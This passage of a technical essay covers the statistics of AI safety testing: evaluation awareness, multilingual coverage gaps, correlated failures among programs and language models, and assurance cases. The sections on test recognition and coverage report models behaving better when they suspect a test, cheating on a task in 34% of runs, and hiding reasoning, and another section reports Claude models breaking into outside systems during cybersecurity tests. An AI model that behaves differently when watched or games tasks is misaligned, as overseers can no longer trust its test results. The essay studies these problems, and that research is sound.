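Even a repaired theorem would assume that the tester knows the probe's sensitivity. Measuring it requires examples of inputs that put the model in its trigger state, and a tester who had those would already know about the trigger. A developer could plant a trigger in a copy of the model and measure the probe's sensitivity on that, but the probe might miss a trigger that arose in some other way. The theorem also assumes that the model has only two states and that the tester can sample inputs from actual use.

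If the tester has inputs from actual use, they may not need a probe. Hoeffding's inequality implies that grading the model's answers to 18,445 of these inputs is enough to estimate its average loss to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A probe might be more useful for finding triggers than for measuring the average, since the tester could examine the inputs it flags.

### AI models that recognise tests

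An AI model can cause the mismatch itself if it can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in each. Researchers call this ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. The absence of any sign of a test then triggers the different behavior, and tests rarely reproduce that absence, even though it is normal in use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties overseers rely on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).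 Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

Other developers' models do this too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models, with a score of 60% for Kimi K2.6.

These percentages aren't comparable because they measure different things. A model can consider whether a run is a test without concluding that it is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between a model's ability to tell tests from deployment and its propensity to do so. A model that never raises the question might still answer it correctly when asked.

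Counting a model's written remarks about being tested can miss cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best was about six minutes. Such a model could presumably also notice a test without mentioning it. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

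### From recognition to behaviour

Recognition distorts a test only if the model acts on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls a model evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. Suppose the model recognises a share a of the test runs, fails in a share f₁ of those and fails in a share f₂ of the rest. Its failure rate in testing is

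a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂.

Suppose a model fails at rate f₁ on runs it recognises as tests and at rate f₂ on runs it doesn't. If ordinary use resembles the runs it doesn't recognise, its failure rate in use is f₂. When f₁ and f₂ are equal, the test gives the right estimate of that rate even if the model recognises every run.

If a model's failure rate in runs it recognises as tests differs from its failure rate in other runs, f₂, a high rate of recognition leaves little evidence about f₂. Suppose a model recognises 96% of test runs and never fails in those. After 2,995 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the overall failure rate in testing is still 0.1%, but the limit on f₂ is 0.1%/0.04, or 2.5%, because only about 120 of the runs went unrecognised.

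An informal experiment found a large difference of this kind in one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

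If Fable 5.2 sometimes suspected a test even without the extra line, the 34% includes runs where it was suspicious, and its rate when it suspects nothing could be higher. But the experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice describes the results as very tentative. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with weak scoring, which suggests that good behaviour on obvious traps may not carry over to less obvious ones.

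Test scores can also be too pessimistic. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would normally heed.

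Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the run was an evaluation had no significant effect. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. It can't be the whole explanation, since the same line had little effect on the previous version of Fable.

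Researchers with white-box access can directly suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such an experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This fits the idea that recognising tests had been improving the model's behaviour, although weakening a feature may also damage other parts of its reasoning.

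Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 partly measure whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, as well as whether the model recognises the test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far the model internally treats the situation as a test in a way that affects a real choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. A score that high means that the internal readings connect recognition to something the model did. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the test results in either direction.

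Such a correction needs data from real use. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes this point about every proposed measure of evaluation awareness. A researcher might count how often a model writes that it is being tested, or train a probe on its activations, but would have to observe the model outside tests to check that either measure predicts its behaviour there. Telling a model that it is in a test shows the effect of being told, but the tester still has to assume that the model behaves in real use as it does in tests where it isn't told.

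### Harms missing from the test set

A test set can leave out a harm because its designers didn't think of it. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this the threat-model coverage gap. Developers decide on a list of harms, and human or automated attackers then search for inputs that produce them. Programs do this faster and more cheaply than people. But Gaikwad argues that searching harder rarely reveals that a harm is missing from the list, because noticing this usually takes familiarity with the place where the harm occurs.

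Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. Decades after the devices came into use, researchers found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Testing another thousand light-skinned volunteers would have given a more precise estimate of the device's accuracy for light-skinned people, but it would not have shown how well the device worked for anyone else.

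To look for a similar gap in a language model, Gaikwad took 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, and translated them by machine into five languages. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, gave no unsafe response to the English versions. It gave between five and eight in every other language:

| Language | Unsafe responses to 75 requests |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
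| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Bengali | 8 |
| Swahili | 8 |

The English result supports a 95% upper limit of 3.9% on the rate of unsafe responses to English requests of this kind. In the other five languages, 35 of 375 responses (9.3%) were unsafe. Gaikwad reports a probability of 0.0013 that a difference this large would arise by chance if the true rates were equal. That calculation treats the 375 responses as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests translated five times. A more cautious comparison of English with one language at a time still indicates a higher unsafe rate outside English. Even for Tagalog, which had only five unsafe responses, the probability is about 0.03.

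The accuracy of the rates is less certain. A small AI model graded the responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba responses it marked as unsafe. Gaikwad calls the figures a lower bound, because requests written by native speakers would contain slang and local references that machine translation loses. But if the grading model works badly in Yoruba, it could also mark harmless text as unsafe, and the true rate would then be lower than the reported one. Gaikwad dropped a further 25 requests about copyright because the tested model reproduced English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so those requests were measuring its skill in Yoruba and not its safety.

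Gaikwad also cites a finding of up to 195% more safety failures outside English. That figure compares multi-turn conversations in other languages with single prompts in English, so part of the difference may come from conversation length.

Gaikwad accepts that it helps when developers find missed harms after release and repair the model. In 2023, another team got unsafe responses from GPT-4 to 79% of harmful requests by using other languages, far above the rates in this experiment, although the two studies tested different models. But reports of harm reach developers unevenly. Databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so a harm in Yoruba may be missing from the records for the same reason it was missing from the test set.

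Gaikwad recommends that every benchmark state which languages, legal systems and settings it leaves out. A tester could use this statement in the two-term bound. If a benchmark covers 70% of the expected use, the upper bound on the failure rate in use can't be below 30% without separate evidence about the other 30%, however well the system scores.

### Testing on real conversations

The most direct remedy is to draw test inputs from actual use. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* described a way to do this before a model is released. The method takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each and has the new model continue from there. This addresses all three problems the paper identifies in ordinary tests, which can miss harms, use unrepresentative prompts and be recognised as tests by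 the model. Replayed conversations look like real use because everything before the new model's first response comes from a real conversation.

In terms of the density ratio, replaying earlier conversations brings c close to 1 for people who use the new model as they used the old one. It helps less with new kinds of use. If a model is the first that can run a company's accounts, few earlier conversations will include that request. Long tasks are also hard to replay, because an agent's early actions change the situations it faces later. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents. It concluded that tests should match real runs in length as well as in kind, and built new tests from the failures it had observed.

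Testers outside the laboratory usually can't use this remedy. OpenAI acknowledges that, because user conversations are private, the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to the laboratory that built it. An outside tester can still calculate an upper limit for the test distribution, but has to trust the laboratory's value for c.

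## What an average says about one system, many copies and backups

People often conclude too much from a low average failure probability, even when the test inputs match real use perfectly. The average describes the whole distribution a box came from, but a buyer usually wants to know about that particular box.

The average failure probability limits how common bad boxes can be. By Markov's inequality, the share of boxes with a failure probability of t or more is at most the average divided by t. If the average for a supplier's boxes is 0.0001, at most 1% of them can have a failure probability of 1% or more.

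Nothing stronger follows from the average alone. Each of these fleets has an average failure probability of 0.0001:

| | Boxes that can fail | Failure probability of those boxes | Boxes that fail at least 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 100% | 0.0001 | None |
| Fleet B | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Fleet C | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01% |

Fleet B reaches the limit exactly, so any tighter claim would be false for it. A buyer who knows only the average can't tell which fleet the box came from.

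Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that a development method with a lower average failure probability can be less likely to produce a good enough system. Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of 0.001 or less. With one method, 90% of programs are flawless and 10% have a failure probability of 0.002. With a second method, 99% of programs have a failure probability of 0.0005 and 1% have a failure probability of 0.01. The first method has the lower average, 0.0002 against about 0.0006, but only 90% of its programs meet the requirement, compared with 99% for the second. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no study that had found such a reversal in practice, but they couldn't rule it out.

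### Hidden groups and severe failures

An average failure rate over all inputs can hide a higher rate for one group of users. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a group that supplies a share s of the inputs could have a failure rate as high as 0.0001/s.

A program that calculates drug doses for a hospital where one patient in 1,000 is an infant could get the dose wrong for one infant in ten and still have an overall failure rate of 0.0001. Testing it on 29,956 random patients without a failure would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that its overall failure rate is at most 0.0001. But only about 30 of those patients would be infants, and 30 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate for infants at the same confidence level.

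Littlewood and colleagues describe the usual remedy of dividing the inputs into classes and testing each class separately. Bringing the limit for infants down to 0.0001 would take 29,956 tests on infants alone. The tester also has to think of a group before testing it, and there are far more possible groups than anyone could test.

The failure probability also counts a trivial failure the same as a disastrous one. One billing program might make a $10 mistake on one invoice in 1,000, and another a $1 million mistake on one in 100,000. The second fails a hundredth as often, but its expected loss is $10 per invoice instead of one cent. A tester can average losses instead of failures, but rare, large losses may then account for most of the average, and a test of ordinary length will probably contain none. If the largest possible mistake is $1 million, 2,995 clean tests still allow an expected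 loss of up to $1,000 per invoice.

Aviation rules take severity into account by setting a separate limit for catastrophic failures. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the limit of one per billion hours comes from the requirement that no catastrophic failure should be expected during the operating life of all the aircraft of a given type. A failure rate that seems tiny for one aircraft may be too high for thousands.

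### A million copies of one system

Software companies usually sell many copies of one program, so all their customers depend on the same θ. Suppose a million customers each run a box once a day. In one case, the supplier draws a separate box for each customer from fleet B, where 1% of boxes fail once in 100 runs and the rest never fail. In the other, the supplier draws a single box and gives everyone an exact copy.

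| On the first day | A million separately drawn boxes | A million copies of one box |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 995 |
| Chance of no failures | Practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of more than 1,000 failures | Practically zero | 1% |

With separate boxes, the good and bad draws balance out, and the number of failures a day is nearly always between 70 and 130. With copies, the supplier makes only one draw, so there are either no failures or about 10,000 a day, and never close to the expected 100.

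If every failure costs the same and the costs add up, the expected loss is the same for separate boxes and copies. The difference between them matters when large losses are disproportionately harmful. An insurer who can pay up to 1,000 claims a day would almost certainly survive with separate boxes, but would have a 1% chance of ruin with copies. Fleet C is more extreme, because a supplier who copied one box from it would face a one in 10,000 chance that all million copies fail every time.

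Copies do have an advantage, because tests on some of them provide evidence about all the others. If the supplier releases the box to 1,000 customers first, a bad box has only a 0.004% chance of getting through the first day without a failure. It would cause about ten failures that day on average, instead of 10,000 with a full release, and a single repair would then fix every copy. A trial with 1,000 separately drawn boxes would provide almost no evidence about which of the other 999,000 are bad. However, a small release won't catch a fault that appears only later, such as on a particular date, and that fault could affect every copy at once.

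### Why independently written programs fail together

An identical copy is also a poor backup against design faults, because both copies fail if they receive the same input in the same state. Small differences in timing can help. Littlewood and colleagues cite records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of software-caused failures. Many of those failures depended on the exact state of the machine, which differed between the two copies.

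For better protection, engineers can have separate teams write programs to the same specification, a method called N-version programming. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this figure is usually too optimistic, even if the teams work independently.

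Their argument uses the difficulty of each input, d(x), which is the share of possible programs that fail on input x, with more weight on the programs that developers are more likely to write. For a particular input, two independently chosen programs both fail with probability d(x) × d(x). Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

chance that both fail = E[d(X)²] = (E[d(X)])² + variance of d(X),

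where X is an input drawn at random. The term (E[d(X)])² is what independent failures would give. A variance can't be negative, so the true figure is at least as high. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never arise.

For example, suppose a program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the 1% of inputs that are difficult, and never fails on the rest. One program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, a hundred times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. The rate is higher because the first program fails only on difficult inputs, where the second also has a 10% chance of failing. The backup still reduces failures by a factor of ten.

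Majority voting among three programs can do worse than a single program. If one program fails on an input with probability d, the input's difficulty, then at least two of three fail with probability 3d² − 2d³, which is higher than d when d is above one half. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five inputs, two of which have difficulties of 0.6 and 0.7. One program fails with probability 0.0058, and two fail together with probability 0.0037, compared with 0.00003 if their failures were independent. By the voting formula, a majority of three would fail with probability 0.0063, slightly more often than one program.

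These results are averages over all the programs that the teams might have written. A particular pair of programs, each with a failure probability of 0.001, might never fail together or might fail only together. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers have to measure how often the actual programs fail together, because they can't calculate it from the separate failure rates.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

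chance that both fail = E[d_A(X)] × E[d_B(X)] + covariance of d_A(X) and d_B(X).

The covariance can be negative. Suppose method A has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest, and method B has the same difficulties but with a different, non-overlapping 1%. Programs from A and B then never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, but they thought it reasonable to expect two methods to differ at least somewhat.

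Using a different method for a backup isn't always better. If method B has a difficulty of 0.2 on the inputs that are hard for method A, the probability that a program from A and a program from B both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002. That is twice the probability for two programs from method A, however different the methods are on other inputs.

### Testing the theory with people and AI agents

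Knight and Leveson (1986) reported the best-known experiment on this question in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a program that others had already tested extensively.

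The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the joint failures that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities.

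The same mistake didn't always produce the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Two other programs failed because the students who wrote them forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. One failed 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

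Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently on this problem, but they didn't conclude that backups are useless. According to Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes among three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some of these groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience.

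Difficulty doesn't always vary this much. For one relatively simple problem, the difficulty function estimated from more than 6,000 programs was fairly flat, so random pairs of programs would fail together about as often as if they failed independently. Several programs still had identical patterns of failure, usually because their programmers had made the same mistake. A flat difficulty function doesn't rule this out. Suppose 10% of programs fail on one half of the inputs and another 10% fail on the other half. Every input then has a difficulty of 0.1, and a random pair fails together 1% of the time, as it would under independence, even though two programs from the same 10% fail on exactly the same inputs.

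In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models, each writing in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of these, 27 had no failures on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, but only 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometry mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

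Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, a majority vote failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program, but the worst groups failed on 419. These results would be explained if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A vote would then fail on all 419 whenever at least two of its three programs came from those 18, which is true of 31% of groups, and that alone would give an average of 131 failures. Voting removed almost all the scattered failures, including those of one program that failed 10,469 times, but not the failures that many programs shared.

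*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the model's instructions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest a program has to accept, where a backup may be especially important. The comparison with independence treats all the tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described.

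### Shared errors among AI models

AI models also often make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two good models would then agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

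Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If they all used the same model and job description, they would all reject the same 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The different models' rejections therefore overlapped more than those of independent systems would, but less than those of copies of one system. Some of the 20% may have been rejected correctly because they were unsuitable for the job.

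Shared mistakes limit how much voting can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote missed some of these because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

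*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much information a panel of nine AI judges provides. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so by the design-effect formula the panel is worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, or 51 in total, where independence predicts fewer than one.

Correlations between pairs can still understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined the share of questions that all 67 models got wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those questions. For open-ended questions, estimates of this share based on pairwise correlations were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, almost all were answered correctly by at least one model, possibly because some models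 guessed correctly.

Models' forecasting errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. One of the three was GPT-4o, an older model, so the figure may not apply to current models.

Shared errors are a particular problem when a tester uses one AI model to mark another's answers, because a mistake that both models make looks like a pass. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simple version in which two models judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

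p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36, the chance that both err is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate marker can therefore be more useful than one whose errors are less correlated.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 openly available models, using probes that read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

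They also propose a check that doesn't need an answer key. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, so counting these cases gives a lower limit on the rate of shared errors. In their example, both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, but both also accept the true one in only 6 of those 10. The check finds those 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true statement, so its answers are consistent and the check can't detect the shared error.

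## How test statistics are combined with other evidence in a safety claim

An upper limit on a system's failure rate doesn't by itself show that the system is safe enough to use. Engineers must also connect the limit to the conditions of use and to the harm a failure would do. They set out this reasoning in an assurance case (also called a safety case), a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

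### An argument for one chatbot

Suppose a retailer wants a chatbot to grant refunds without human approval. A failure is a refund that the retailer's rules don't allow. The argument for using the chatbot has five premises:

1. Tested rate: the tester drew 2,995 test conversations at random, and the markers noticed no failures. With 95% confidence, noticed failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations.
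2. Correct scoring: the markers notice at least half of all failures, so the failure rate in testing is below 0.002.
3. Match between test and use: at most 0.1% of real conversations are of kinds that the test left out or nearly left out. No other conversation is more than twice as likely in use as in testing. The failure rate in use is therefore below 2 × 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.005.
4. Unchanged system: the chatbot in service has the same model, instructions and tools as the one in the test.
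5. Tolerable loss: no wrong refund costs more than $200, so the expected loss is below 0.005 × $200 = $1 per conversation. The chatbot saves $4 per conversation in staff time.

The retailer concludes that the chatbot is worth using. Only the tested rate comes from the binomial calculation. The premises about scoring and match make the final limit five times as high.

The retailer should also allow for the chance that a premise is false. Suppose the retailer is 99% sure of the match premise. If the premise is false, the chatbot might fail in every conversation, so the 1% doubt could add 0.01 × $200 = $2 to the expected loss per conversation. Ten times as many clean tests would lower the original limit from $1 to $0.28 but leave the $2 unchanged. Payment software that blocked automatic refunds above $20 would cut both figures by 90%.

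Black-box tests give different amounts of support to the five premises.

| Premise | What tests can contribute | What else the retailer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tested rate | The limit itself | Records of how the tester drew the conversations |
| Correct scoring | The share of planted failures that markers catch | A reason to think real failures are as easy to notice |
| Match between test and use | Failure rates for the kinds of conversation in the test | Records of actual use, and monitoring for new kinds |
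| Unchanged system | Signs of a change, if it alters the answers to repeated tests | Control over updates, or a comparison of the installed files |
| Tolerable loss | Nothing | Knowledge of the costs, and a decision about how much loss to accept |

A small test can check the scoring premise. If a tester plants five randomly chosen failures and the markers catch them all, the retailer can be 95% confident that the markers catch at least half, because markers who caught only half would catch all five just 3% of the time. But the tester can plant only failures they already know about, and unknown failures may be harder to notice.

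Anthropic faced this difficulty when it searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter, followed by a review by Claude. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is weak evidence that the search misses few incidents. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that caught only 47% of incidents would find all four 5% of the time. The four were also probably easier to find than average, since someone had already found them.

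Once the chatbot is in service, monitoring can replace the match premise. If the same markers find no failures in 1,197 randomly chosen real conversations, the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate in use is below 0.005, whatever the test distribution was. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.005 would make about six wrong refunds in those conversations, costing up to $1,200 in total. The retailer can afford to measure the failure rate this way because each wrong refund costs little.

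### Bloomfield and Rushby on understanding the design

Some systems have to meet a far stricter limit. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) argues that testing alone cannot give very high confidence that a system is safe, because it would take an impractical number of tests and because the assumptions are demanding even for a failure probability of one in 1,000. For example, to check that the future will resemble the past, someone has to examine the system for effects that build up over time, such as a memory that slowly fills, so the statistical argument already depends on some knowledge of the design.

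Engineers of conventional safety-critical systems use design knowledge to justify a prior belief that a system contains no faults. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor is 95% confident of this. After n hours without a failure, the assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to justify expecting another 10n hours without one.

Most of the assessor's confidence here comes from the design evidence. An observer with no useful prior knowledge would give the system only a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10n hours, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. The assessor would give it at least a 96% chance, but that chance was already at least 95% before any testing, because a system without faults never fails.

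A manufacturer can extend such a claim in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need to fly a billion hours in its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year. With the same prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and each safe year then supports a longer period. The earliest passengers face the most uncertainty, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable because the evidence at each stage is enough for the flying planned in the next. They report that Philip Koopman, a critic of bootstrapping, accepts it only when it starts from justified prior confidence and not from test results alone.

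AI components lack this starting point, because nobody can examine the billions of weights in a large neural network and conclude that it probably has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. For example, if a drone is safe as long as it stays in a certain area, a conventional navigation system can check its position and take over at the boundary. Engineers can assess the guard by conventional methods, however opaque the AI is.

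A guard can also greatly reduce the amount of testing. The chance that the drone leaves the area on a flight is

P(AI heads out) × P(guard fails, given that the AI heads out).

Suppose 2,995 clean flights limit the first probability to 0.001, and 29,956 clean trials of the guard limit the second to 0.0001. Their product is then at most one in ten million. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Supporting the same claim by testing the complete drone would take about 23 million clean flights.

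The saving depends on testing the guard in the situations where it will have to act. If strong winds make the AI head out and make it harder for the guard to turn the drone back, trials in calm air will underestimate the second probability. The engineers need to understand both the AI and the guard well enough to anticipate this.

Many guards have to use AI themselves. For example, a guard that checks whether a self-driving car is about to hit someone must recognise people. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. During the last 5.6 seconds, its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same perception would have had the same problem. A simple emergency-braking system could be easier to verify, but it would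 brake abruptly and would not deal with every hazard. Sometimes it is best to change the task, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

Guards also need a clear definition of unsafe behaviour. A boundary on a map provides one, but no comparable rule exists for recognising bad medical advice from a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this strategy depends on well-defined safety requirements, and their proposal is most convincing for machines that do a limited job.

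### The verifier scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*

A more ambitious approach is to prove that the AI system itself is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. The result could be a proof that no violation can occur, a sound upper bound on the probability of one, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

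Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with black-box fuzzing at level 4 and sound probability bounds at level 9. The low rank makes sense for adaptive fuzzing, because a search that finds no failures does not give a simple upper bound on the failure rate in use.

Independent random sampling from a stated distribution should rank higher than this, because it does give a limit after a finite number of tests. If the tester draws the situations from the world model, the limit applies to the same probability as a level 9 bound. Unlike a level 9 bound, the sampled limit will be false in a small share of test campaigns, but reducing this share takes relatively few extra tests. For a failure rate of 0.001, lowering the share from 5% to one in a billion raises the number of clean tests needed from 2,995 to 20,713.

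Sampling has more serious disadvantages than its error rate. It takes more tests to show that failures are rarer, while a mathematical argument might limit the failure rate to one in a trillion as easily as one in 1,000. Sampling also limits only the average failure rate across inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input, including the ones an attacker would choose.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that empirical tests rely on strong assumptions about how a system will be used. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing intervention, for example, a tester might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. (The confidence level for this limit is only 63%, and the 95% limit is about three failures per million miles.) They note that even this conclusion could become false if human drivers began to drive more aggressively around such cars.

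But a proof could fail for the same reason if the world model contained only the old style of driving. Dalrymple and colleagues address this by requiring the model to include all relevant future effects, erring on the side of caution. A model with very aggressive drivers could cover conditions that no tester has yet seen. But someone has to think of those conditions and describe them correctly, and for a general-purpose AI system the list could be endless. Bloomfield and Rushby call the whole approach speculative. The scale ranks how strong a conclusion is within a world model, not how likely the model is to be right, so a limit estimated by sampling real service can be more trustworthy than a level 9 bound from a poor model.

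### How AI developers and reviewers use test evidence

Frontier AI developers mostly combine tests with looser evidence. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests of whether a model does the right thing on a given input. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built, and that the claim can be no sounder than those evaluations.

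An evaluation can be sound and still not support the claim it is cited for. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares AI evaluations with laboratory experiments. Finding errors planted in published laboratory instructions does not show that a model can help someone fix a failed experiment. For the retailer's chatbot, failure in the test was nearly the same thing as harm in service, but in an argument about biological weapons, the link between the two is a separate premise that needs its own evidence.

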